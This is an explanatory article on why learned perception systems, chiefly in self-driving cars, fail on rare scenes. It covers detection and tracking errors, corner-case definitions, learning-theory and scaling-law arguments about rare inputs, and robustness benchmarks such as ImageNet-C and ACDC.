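# Long-tail perception failures and what they predict about rare-input errors in general AI

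## What a long-tail perception failure is

A long-tail perception failure is a mistake a machine makes about what is in front of it in a kind of scene it has rarely or never encountered. Perception here means turning sensor data into a description of what is present, not deciding how to respond. The long tail is the many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what the system encounters. For example, a driver may go years without seeing a lorry on its side but see something unusual on the road almost every week.

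Cars provide the best record of such failures because many already drive with learned vision systems, operators count the miles, and regulators collect crash reports. The record should grow under the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to monitor performance after deployment and to fit each vehicle with a data recorder.

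### One scene, from camera to planner

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour along a residential street on Halloween evening, and a man in an inflatable dinosaur costume is about to cross from between two parked cars. The car's cameras take ten frames a second, so the car moves a little over a metre between frames.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which a chain of software modules takes over from there. Perception finds and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their position and speed. Prediction forecasts where each will be over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, throttle and braking.

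Two steps of perception matter here, detection and tracking. In each frame, the detector draws a box around every object it finds and gives it a class, such as "pedestrian", and a score for how well the object fits that class. The system discards boxes with low scores. The tracker then links the remaining boxes from frame to frame, so that ten boxes in a second become one pedestrian walking left at 1.5 metres per second.

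The costume can cause errors at several points in this chain. Because it has a tail and no visible face, the detector may give it a pedestrian score of 0.2, below the threshold of 0.5. The detector then produces no box, the tracker has nothing to link, and the planner proceeds as though the road were empty. Alternatively, the detector may draw the box correctly but label it a bush. The planner then has an obstacle at the kerb, but the prediction module forecasts no movement for a bush, so the car keeps its speed.

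The tracker can fail even when the detector mostly works. To guard against false alarms, it might require three boxes in a row before it accepts a new object. If the detector finds the man in two frames, misses him in the next and then finds him again, the count starts over, and the car has meanwhile travelled more than three metres. A tracker can also lose an object it has already accepted. If the man walks behind a van, the tracker might delete his track after a second without a box, then treat him as a new object with no history when he reappears.

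Errors of this kind carry over into later stages. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining camera and laser data, points out that modules often pass on only a few descriptors, such as position and velocity, and that modular designs have not yet shown a practical way to stop errors from accumulating between stages. A planner that receives only a list of boxes cannot check the image for the man the detector missed.

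Finally, a car may perceive a scene correctly and still respond badly. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, but the sensible response is to take another route or turn round. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *ExceptionDrive* that the same vehicle may call for stopping when it blocks the lane, yielding when it stands in a junction, or passing carefully when there is room beside it. They edited hazards into images of real driving scenes, and the planned paths of seven systems entered the hazard area in 78 to 92 per cent of cases. That figure does not separate systems that never registered the hazard from systems that registered it and drove on. Strictly, only the first is a perception failure, and outsiders who know only about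 the crash often cannot tell which occurred.

The distinction is harder to draw in newer designs. In end-to-end driving, developers train one network, or several closely coupled ones, on the whole process from sensor data to driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's switch to a single network to 2024. One reason for the change, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, is that detection scores are only weakly related to planning quality. Some developers keep intermediate steps that can be inspected. Waymo's network, for example, still produces a description of objects, and a separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. The man in the costume can fool any of these designs, but if a network goes straight from pixels to steering, an investigator may have no bounding box to examine.

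The choice of sensors also changes which scenes cause trouble. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, while Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so it would detect a solid shape where the dinosaur stands even if the camera image fitted no known class. Waymo (2026) argues that its more than 200 million miles of driving have shown that cameras alone are insufficient. Those miles support combining sensors, but they are weaker evidence about a camera-only fleet because Waymo's cars drove them with radar and lidar as well.

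### Rare, hard and novel

"Rare", "hard" and "novel" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A rare input is one that a system seldom encounters. A hard input carries little information about what the system needs to detect. For example, a pedestrian 150 metres away at dusk may fill a few dozen pixels, and no analysis can recover detail the camera did not record. Such pedestrians are hard to detect but not rare, since they appear every evening. A novel input is unlike anything in the system's training data, however common it may be elsewhere. Traffic on the left is novel to a system trained only on data from France, though it is normal in Britain.

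An ice-cream van with a giant plastic cone on its roof is rare, but it is easy to recognise when it is twenty metres ahead at noon. The sensors have a full view of it, and below the roof it looks like any other van.

More training data helps a detector with rare objects but not with hard ones. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, a study from Waymo, built a method for finding the rare ones. They trained five copies of a detector from different random starting points and looked for objects on which the copies disagreed. Disagreement can mean that an object is rare or that it is hard, so they used a crude rule to remove the hard ones, keeping only objects less than 50 metres away with more than 200 lidar points on them. Most of the remaining objects were rare, since the copies disagreed about them even though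 the sensors had recorded plenty of data on them.

Their results show how an average can hide the problem. They compared a detector trained only on human labels with a cheaper one trained mostly on labels made by another model. The two did about equally well on common vehicles. On large vehicles, which are scarcer, the first reached an average precision of 60.2 and the second 43.6 (the score runs to 100, and rises with objects found and falls with false reports). Jiang and colleagues then selected about 3 per cent of the remaining data, sent the rare objects to human labellers, and retrained the cheaper detector. Its performance on rare subsets rose by about 31 per cent. The method can only select rare objects that somebody has already recorded.

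### Training data, distribution shift and operating domain

The training distribution is the mix of situations that a system's training examples come from, including how often they involve motorways, rain or cyclists. Distribution shift is a difference between that mix, or the mix used for testing, and the inputs the system receives in use. A car trained in a city in dry weather encounters distribution shift when it drives into the country, or when it snows in the city.

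Long-tail failures can occur without a distribution shift. If a kind of scene makes up one in a million of all scenes, and a developer collects 500,000 scenes at random from the roads where the car will drive, the chance that none of them is of that kind is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^500,000, or about 61 per cent. So when the car first meets such a scene, it will more likely than not have been trained on no scenes of that kind, even though its training data came from the same roads.

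Developers limit shift by restricting an automated driving system to an operating domain (the industry term is "operational design domain"), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it is approved to drive. Nebot and Berrio Perez recount that Waymo started its service in Austin, Texas, in a bounded area and enlarged it as results came in. Such a boundary keeps out snow or unfamiliar cities quite well, but it does little about the dinosaur, who crosses the street inside the operating domain.

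Only some cars on the road have an automated driving system in this sense. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the usual vocabulary, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed but the human driver must remain fully engaged, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, in which the system performs the whole driving task, although at Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request. The level depends on the role the design assigns to the human, whatever that person actually does, so someone who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver.

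This matters when counting perception failures because, under driver assistance, an attentive human brakes for the man in the costume, and quite possibly nobody learns that the detector missed him. When a crash does happen, both the system and its supervisor have failed. A driverless taxi has no supervisor at the wheel, so a missed object is less likely to go unnoticed. Miles driven under one arrangement are therefore poor evidence about miles driven under the other. Automatic emergency braking is outside the SAE levels because it intervenes only for a moment, but it also depends on detecting what is ahead.

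### Two ways to define a corner case

A corner case is a single rare or unusual situation that a system may handle badly. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) gives an early definition for driving, "a non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". A person in a dinosaur costume stepping off the kerb fits this definition, but the same costume in a shop window doesn't, because it isn't in the car's way.

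Some of the same researchers later replaced the single formula with a list of types. In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) extended their five-level scheme from the year before, which orders cases by how difficult they are to recognise automatically. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
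| Pixel | The image itself | The setting sun blinds the camera as the car turns west |
| Domain | The general look or rules of the surroundings | A car from continental Europe leaves the Channel Tunnel and meets traffic on the left |
| Object | A thing absent from the training data | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Known things in odd places or numbers | A tree lies in the road after a storm |
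| Scenario | The way events unfold over time | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) extends the scheme from cameras to radar and lidar. It also adds a "method layer" for cases that arise from the learned model itself and that a person looking at the scene might never suspect.

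A list like this helps people stage or collect test scenes, and it can be written without access to any particular model. But it mixes frequency, danger and unfamiliarity. Breitenstein and colleagues include overtaking a cyclist, which is risky and common, and an open railway crossing that the system has never encountered but can safely drive over. Whether the crossing belongs on the list depends entirely on the training data.

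The other approach uses the training data to define corner cases. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) count an input as a corner case when its probability under the training data is close to zero. A snow-covered street is then a corner case for a model trained in Phoenix but not for one trained in Oslo. This definition doesn't need a list of corner cases, but it does need an estimate of the probability, which is least reliable where training data are scarce. The definition also ignores danger, so a strange cloud may count as a corner case just as a strange animal in the lane does.

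### How a high score can hide a complete failure

Ordinary testing can miss these failures, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a test set contains one million frames, about 28 hours of driving. In 500 of them a person in a full-body costume is in the road, and the system misses that person every time. It makes another 500 mistakes scattered among the remaining frames. The system is right on 99.9 per cent of all frames, but its detection rate for people in costume is zero. If engineers fixed this fault completely, the overall score would rise to 99.95 per cent.

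If each person stays in view for five seconds, the 500 frames show only ten people.

The arithmetic is that of a weighted average. If kind *k* makes up a share $p_k$ of all frames and the system is wrong on a share $e_k$ of that kind, the overall error rate is

$$E = \sum_k p_k e_k .$$

A kind with a very small $p_k$ adds almost nothing to $E$, even when $e_k$ is 1, but many such kinds together can account for all of $E$. Suppose 200 kinds each make up one frame in 200,000. Together they make up 0.1 per cent of frames, so a system that fails on all of them and is perfect on everything else again scores 99.9 per cent. A test of 20,000 frames would contain few of the 200 kinds, so most of the system's weaknesses might well go undetected.

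Any test will miss some kinds of scene, and the only evidence about these is indirect, from failures that have already happened on other kinds. How much can one infer from those failures about ones nobody has seen yet? The question is better defined for driving than for general-purpose models, the language and multimodal models that people use for many different tasks. In driving, approved roads limit the inputs, and miles measure exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted. General-purpose models have no fixed operating domain, and a million queries to one of them may have far less in common than a million miles of road.

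## Theory: why learned systems stay weak on rare inputs

The weighted average that hides rare failures in a test score also governs training. Developers train a network by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, averaged over the training data. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. At each step the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out how a slight change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss on that batch (the gradient), and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. With $p_k$ as the share of kind $k$ in the training data and $\ell_k$ as the network's loss on it, the gradient of the average loss $L$ is

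$$\nabla L = \sum_k p_k \nabla \ell_k ,$$

so the average push towards fixing a fault is proportional to how often the fault appears.

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. Suppose one training scene in a million shows such a rider, and the system fails on every one, with a loss of 1 each time. These failures add 0.000001 to the average loss. Reducing the loss on every ordinary scene by 0.0001 would lower the average a hundred times as much as eliminating the failures completely.

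### If one example is enough

Small pushes can still add up over a long training run. The question is how much data that takes, and the most favourable case is a learner that needs to encounter each kind of scene only once. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed such a learner. It stores every example, answers correctly on any kind it has stored, and fails on all others. After $n$ random examples, a kind with probability $p$ is still missing with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the expected error is

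$$E_n = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^n .$$

The unseen mass is the probability that the next input belongs to a kind absent from the training data. A kind that makes up a fraction $p$ of inputs usually appears in the training data by the time the number of examples, $n$, reaches about $1/p$, so a kind ten times rarer requires about ten times as much data.

How fast the total error falls depends on how the frequencies are spread. Hutter used a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. Word frequencies in text roughly follow this pattern. A smaller β means a heavier tail. The tenth kind is 100 times rarer than the first when β = 2, but only about 18 times rarer when β = 1.25. Under this distribution, the memorising learner's error falls as $n^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$.

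That is slow because the kinds differ in frequency. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives the contrasting case of $K$ equally common kinds. The error then falls exponentially, as $e^{-n/K}$, because all the kinds turn up at about the same time.

### Mobileye's signal-to-noise argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026) that gradient descent does considerably worse than this, because common scenes interfere with what the network is learning about rare ones. Both work for Mobileye, which sells driving systems, and their posts present the problem together with the company's remedy.

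The analysis uses a small network with one hidden layer. Nine in ten training examples are variations of one common input with two correct answers, and each example's label is picked from the two with equal probability. Ordinary driving is often like this, since one driver changes lanes where another stays put. The remaining tenth consists of many rare inputs whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, each with one correct answer.

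For a network to answer a rare input correctly, one particular quantity inside the network has to grow. If the input has probability $p$, it appears about $pT$ times over $T$ training steps. Each appearance pushes the quantity in the same direction, so the signal grows in proportion to $pT$.

The common input appears in most of the other steps. Even if the network already gives each of the two answers a probability of one half, the label shows only one of them, so the step pushes the weights one way or the other at random. The inputs have $d$ dimensions, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a random push lies along the direction that matters for the rare input. Random pushes partly cancel, and the sum of $T$ of them grows as $\sqrt{T}$. The noise is therefore about $\sqrt{T/d}$, which gives

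$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td} .$$

To learn the rare input reliably, the network needs this ratio to reach at least about 1, which requires

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2} .$$

Because $p$ is squared, learning a scenario that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times the data. With $d$ = 1,000, learning an input that appears once in 100,000 examples takes about 10 million steps, and learning one that appears once in a million takes about a billion. In the second case, the network has to encounter the input about 1,000 times, whereas Hutter's learner has to encounter it only once.

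The last step turns this into a rate for the total error. Suppose the network has learned every kind down to rank $i$. The remaining kinds have a combined probability ε proportional to $i^{1-\beta}$, and the kind at the boundary has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, which equals $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$ up to a constant. Substituting this for $p$ gives

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}} , \qquad \varepsilon \propto T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)} .$$

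For β = 2 the exponent is 1/4, and for β = 1.25 it is 1/10. Each is half the memorising learner's exponent, which makes a large difference to the resources required.

| Zipf exponent β | Memorising learner (Hutter) | Data to halve its error | Gradient descent (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua) | Data to halve its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times | $T^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| 1.25 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times | $T^{-1/10}$ | 1,024 times |

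### How far the noise argument holds

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's result shows a weakness of a training method. They overstate it by calling it an information-theoretic limit. Each rare input in their construction has one fixed label, so a single example contains all the information needed to label that input, and a lookup table would get it right from then on.

Even for that method, the noise matters only when the input is rare enough. Any learner of this type needs about $1/p$ examples to see the input once. The noise requirement, $1/(dp^2)$, is larger than this only when $p$ is below $1/d$. With 1,000 dimensions, the number of examples needed grows as $1/p^2$ only for kinds of input rarer than one in 1,000.

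The noise should also fade as training proceeds. In the post's ideal network, the hidden units that handle rare inputs are off when the common input appears. These units receive no gradient while they are off, so common examples would no longer disturb them. The random-walk estimate therefore applies to the period before the units have specialised, and the appendix contains no calculation of how long that period lasts.

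Developers also mostly train large models with Adam or a close relative rather than plain gradient descent. These methods adjust the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) compares gradient descent with sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam, on a problem whose only difficulty is that some classes are rare. Gradient descent learned each class at a speed that depended on its frequency, while sign descent learned all of them at the same speed. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025), found that a larger vocabulary slows gradient descent most when the frequency of the *k*th most common word is proportional to 1/*k*, as it is in ordinary text. Both results concern how quickly training fits the examples it has,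 and neither problem contains Mobileye's coin-toss labels. The results make the squared penalty less likely for networks trained with Adam but don't rule it out.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a particular network. They divide the training data into safety-critical events, which have a small probability $p$, and normal events, which on average contribute nothing to the gradient. They compare two estimates of the gradient, one from all the data and one that sets the contribution of normal events to zero. Both are correct on average. But if individual gradients are about as large on normal events as on critical ones, the first estimate has at least $1/p$ times the variance of the second, or at least a million times for events that occur once in a million samples. Liu and Feng call this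 growth exponential in rarity, which they define as $-\log_{10} p$, so the variance grows in proportion to $1/p$.

A calculation connects this with Mobileye's result. If each critical event contributes a gradient of size $g$, the average gradient is $pg$, while individual gradients vary by about $g$. Averaging over $n$ samples reduces that variation to $g/\sqrt{n}$, so the average can be distinguished from the noise only once $n$ exceeds about $1/p^2$. Removing the normal events reduces the variation in individual gradients to $\sqrt{p}\,g$, so $n$ needs to exceed only $1/p$. Filtering the data therefore gives the same rate as the memorising learner.

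The squared penalty depends on training with unweighted data, which developers can partly avoid. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that searching fleet recordings for rare events and simulating more of them both strengthen the signal. Mobileye's Meteor tool is meant to automate the search. By their formula, raising a scenario's share of the training data from one in a million to one in ten thousand would cut the training steps it needs by a factor of 10,000.

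Somebody still has to know what to look for and find the examples, which may take as much driving as before. Liu and Feng add that existing methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one, but the ratio in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one. In an earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), they also warn against collecting only crashes, because a network needs near misses too if it is to learn how to avoid a crash.

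Liu and Feng disagree with the Mobileye posts on one point. They argue that rarity itself is the problem, whether or not the distribution has a long tail. This is right for any single scenario, since the requirement on $T$ depends only on $p$ and $d$. The Zipf exponent does affect how fast the error over all scenarios falls.

### Why networks memorise single examples

A random dataset with a long tail will contain many kinds of scene exactly once. Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a good learner has to memorise these single examples, including ones that look like noise.

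Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations. "Pedestrian", for instance, might include people with umbrellas, people on crutches and people in dinosaur costumes. Some subpopulations that appear once in $n$ examples have a frequency of around $1/n$ and will probably appear again, while others are so rare that they probably won't. The learner can't tell from one example which kind of subpopulation it came from. Memorising an example from the rarer kind does little harm to accuracy, but ignoring one from the more frequent kind lowers accuracy on its whole subpopulation, so the learner does best to memorise both. Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that a model labels an example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it.

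Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th has frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15 per cent when there are ten equally common classes.

Anything that limits memorisation, such as compressing a network, therefore harms rare groups most. A developer who shrinks a detector to fit a car's computer should check its performance on rare objects separately.

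Feldman assumes that what a model learns from one member of a subpopulation carries over to the others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. Memorisation also doesn't help with a subpopulation that has no training examples.

### What language-model scaling laws show

The Mobileye posts cite the scaling laws of language models to support their estimate. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. The posts attribute exponents below 0.1 to the "Chinchilla law". With an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold takes $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, times as much data.

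The source of the Chinchilla law is Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Their exponents are therefore about three times those in the posts. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the fitting procedure, and their corrected exponents are higher still, at 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With an exponent of 0.28, reducing the data term a hundredfold takes about 14 million times the data, and with 0.37 about 300,000 times. Both are impractical, but they are more than twelve orders of magnitude below the figure in the posts.

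An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), did report exponents below 0.1: 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. But it fitted the whole loss, without a constant such as the 1.69 above. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, going from 100 billion to a trillion tokens cuts the data term nearly in half, from 0.34 to 0.18. The constant and the data term together fall only 8 per cent, from 2.03 to 1.87, which looks like a much smaller exponent. The exponent for compute is also lower than the one for data, because extra compute is used for a larger model as well as more data. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) puts the compute exponent at about 0.1 even with a constant in the fit. An exponent of 0.1 is therefore defensible for some purposes, but not as Chinchilla's exponent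 for data.

A more basic problem is that the posts' calculation starts from a loss or error of 0.01, and no language model could reach a loss that low on ordinary text. Language-model loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, not an error rate. Most sentences can continue in several ways, so even a perfect model has a positive loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimate at 1.69 per token.

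The Mobileye calculation extends a curve by a factor of $10^{20}$, and extrapolating that far is unsafe in any case. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and found alternative curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

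### Scaling laws for driving models

Driving models also follow scaling laws. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, used 447,000 hours of human driving recorded by Waymo's vehicles to train 84 models of different sizes. The models predicted how the car and nearby road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The loss fell as a power of the compute, $C$, and adding a constant to the power law improved the fit significantly. For the best use of compute, the number of training examples should grow as $C^{0.44}$, so ten times the compute calls for about 2.8 times the examples.

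Baniodeh and colleagues also let the models drive in simulation, where each action affects what happens next. A run counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell along a similar curve as compute grew. This is encouraging for efforts to improve driving by scaling, but they caution that their range of compute was too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance. They also don't know what the constant represents. It could reflect real unpredictability in traffic, the limited dataset, overlapping examples or the coarse description of each scene.

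The study provides little evidence about rare perception failures. Its models were given the output of perception, a list of road users with their positions and sizes, so the study doesn't test detection. The results are also averaged over all scenarios, not broken down by rarity, and the authors acknowledge that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates the data.

Other driving studies are more relevant to the premises of the Mobileye argument. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models on 30,000 hours of driving and found large gains from increasing the share of long-tail scenarios. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the same work showed adding rare scenarios to be more effective than adding random ones. This result would be expected under both the Mobileye argument and Liu and Feng's. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025)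 instead changes the training task so that the model learns to predict how the scene will develop as well as what the driver will do. This gives the model far more to learn from each recording, and the gains from additional data increased. This suggests that part of the slow scaling comes from training on a single recorded action per scene, which developers can change.

### Whether rare scenes have anything in common

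So far, every estimate of the data required has assumed that learning about one kind of scene doesn't help with another. Hutter's learner treats each kind as a separate entry in a table. In Mobileye's construction, the features that distinguish the rare inputs point in unrelated directions and the labels are arbitrary, so nothing the network learns about one rare input could help it guess the label of another.

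Real scenes are different because rare objects can share parts with common ones. A detector may have learned to recognise a fallen motorcyclist's helmet, arms and legs from thousands of upright people. It might then detect a fallen rider the first time it encounters one, and the number of fallen riders in its training data would matter much less.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied a case between these extremes. They generated artificial data with a grammar whose rules expand each label into parts and those parts into smaller parts. The same rules recur in many examples, so a network that has learned them can classify combinations it has never encountered. The researchers then made some rules rarer than others, following a Zipf distribution.

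When deep networks had to classify these data, the error eventually fell at Hutter's rate, and the data needed to learn a rule grew as $1/p$ rather than $1/p^2$. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would scale even worse than their small one. This experiment showed no sign of that, although its labels had none of the ambiguity that produces the noise in their analysis. When the task was to predict the next token in a sequence, the overall rate depended on the structure of the grammar and no longer on the Zipf exponent. Shared structure can therefore remove the tail's effect on the overall rate in one task but not in another, even when the data come from the same type of grammar.

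How pessimistic to be therefore depends on how much rare scenes share with the rest of the data. If a kind of scene shares nothing with it, any learner needs at least about $1/p$ random examples. Noise may raise that number towards $1/p^2$, and better optimisers or reweighted data can bring it back down to $1/p$, but only shared structure can take it lower. Additional ordinary data should therefore help with a lorry on its side, which is an unusual arrangement of familiar parts, and help much less with an object whose parts are unfamiliar. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that even memorised rare examples can help, because a model can combine what it learned from several of them.

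To investigate how much of the real tail consists of familiar parts, a developer could leave one kind of scene out of training entirely and measure whether the detection rate on it rises as the rest of the dataset grows.

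## Laboratory and track tests of light, geometry and occlusion

Researchers can also change the scene rather than the system's training. They take something the system recognises reliably, change one factor, such as the light, the angle or how much of it is visible, and measure how far performance falls. If everything else stays the same, the change caused the drop. Crash reports rarely isolate a single cause in this way, because a dark road may also be wet and the pedestrian may also be wearing black.

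### What glare, fog and darkness do to an image

A camera pixel measures the light that reaches it during an exposure. A low sun can be more than 10,000 times as bright as the road, so the pixels facing it reach their maximum and record plain white. Some sunlight also scatters in the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which spreads a veil of light over the rest of the image. If a pedestrian's coat measures 20 units and the road behind it 60, the road is three times as bright. A veil of 200 units raises these to 220 and 260, so the road is only 18 per cent brighter. The camera may then shorten its exposure, which darkens the pedestrian in the image.

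In daytime fog, droplets scatter light from the pedestrian out of the camera's view and scatter daylight into it. The contrast $C$ of an object falls with its distance $d$ as

$$C = C_0 e^{-\sigma d} ,$$

where $C_0$ is its contrast in clear air and σ depends on the density of the fog. One definition of visibility is the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, which makes σ about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps about 22 per cent of the original contrast. Software can stretch the contrast again, but it amplifies the noise as well.

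Images taken in the dark are noisy because light arrives as individual photons. A pixel that collects $N$ photons on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. In daylight, a patch of road might give 10,000 photons per pixel and a dark coat 8,000, so the difference of 2,000 is about 20 times the noise. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 80, so the difference is only twice the noise. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs the image, since a car at 40 km/h travels 37 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second.

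These conditions make an image hard, and if the training data contained few such images, they make it novel as well.

Lidar provides its own infrared light, so it works in the dark. Fog weakens its pulses on the way out and on the way back, so the returning signal falls as $e^{-2\sigma d}$. In the example above, about 5 per cent of the clear-air signal would return from 50 metres, along with false echoes from droplets near the car. Bright sunlight adds background noise. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, and fog barely weakens them. Neither sun nor darkness affects radar, and it measures relative speed directly. But its angular detail is coarse, so it may not distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car beside them. It also picks up strong echoes from bridges and drain covers, so many systems discount stationary objects that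 only the radar has detected.

### Corrupted photographs

The best-known test of how networks handle poor image quality is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, at five strengths each. The networks they tested had trained only on clean images.

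Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each network $f$ with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption $c$ at strength $s$, with error rate $E_{s,c}$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} .$$

ResNet-50 did better than AlexNet, averaging 76.7 over the 15 corruptions. It did best on brightness (57) and fog (66), and worst on frosted-glass blur (89). But it was also better on clean images, with an error rate of 23.9 per cent against AlexNet's 43.5. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that corruption caused, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Networks had become more accurate over several years, but corruption still increased their errors by at least as much.

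Large pretrained models handle corrupted images better than earlier networks did. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network with 7 billion parameters that Meta trained on unlabelled images. The researchers kept the network fixed, trained a single linear layer on ImageNet, and reported a score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C. The score is either a plain error rate or, as in 2019, a percentage of AlexNet's error rate, so the true error rate is at most 19.6 per cent. That is lower than ResNet-50's error rate on clean images. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, because this type of training shows a network blurred and recoloured copies of each image.

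The result also holds for object detection. A detector built on DINOv3 had an average precision of 65.6 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of distribution shift. The two sets contain different images, so the shifts may have lowered precision despite the similar scores, but probably not by much.

ImageNet-C simulates fog by laying a cloud pattern over the whole photograph, whereas real fog hides distant things more than near ones. A distant pedestrian in real fog could therefore be harder to detect than the benchmark's average suggests.

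### Driving images in bad weather

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland for several days and selected 4,006 images taken in real conditions, about 1,000 each in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They also drove each route in clear daylight and used GPS to match the two sets of images.

The task is semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The score for each of 19 classes is the area the network labelled correctly divided by the total area that either the network or the annotators gave to that class. The average over classes is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which has a maximum of 100. The annotators took 3.3 hours per image. They first labelled everything they could identify in the bad-weather image, then used the clear image and the surrounding video to label regions they could not make out.

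A network trained only on Cityscapes, a dataset of clear daytime streets, scored 38.0 overall, with 71.2 on cars, 43.1 on pedestrians and 22.1 on riders. Several methods for adapting the network with unlabelled bad-weather images made it worse, but another raised the overall score to 45.7. *ICM* (2026) reports that switching to a DINOv3 network substantially improved the baseline for this kind of adaptation, and that the paper's own method improved it further.

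*LiDSeg* (2026) reaches 75.07 on ACDC, about the same as an older, heavier network at 75.0. Both were trained on ACDC's labelled images, so their training data included bad weather. Part of the rise from 38.0 comes from better network designs. But the images must contain enough information for a score of 75, so missing detail can't explain most of the original loss. Night is still the hardest condition. RefineNet, another network trained on ACDC's labels, scored 55.5 at night and between 65.7 and 68.7 in fog, snow and rain.

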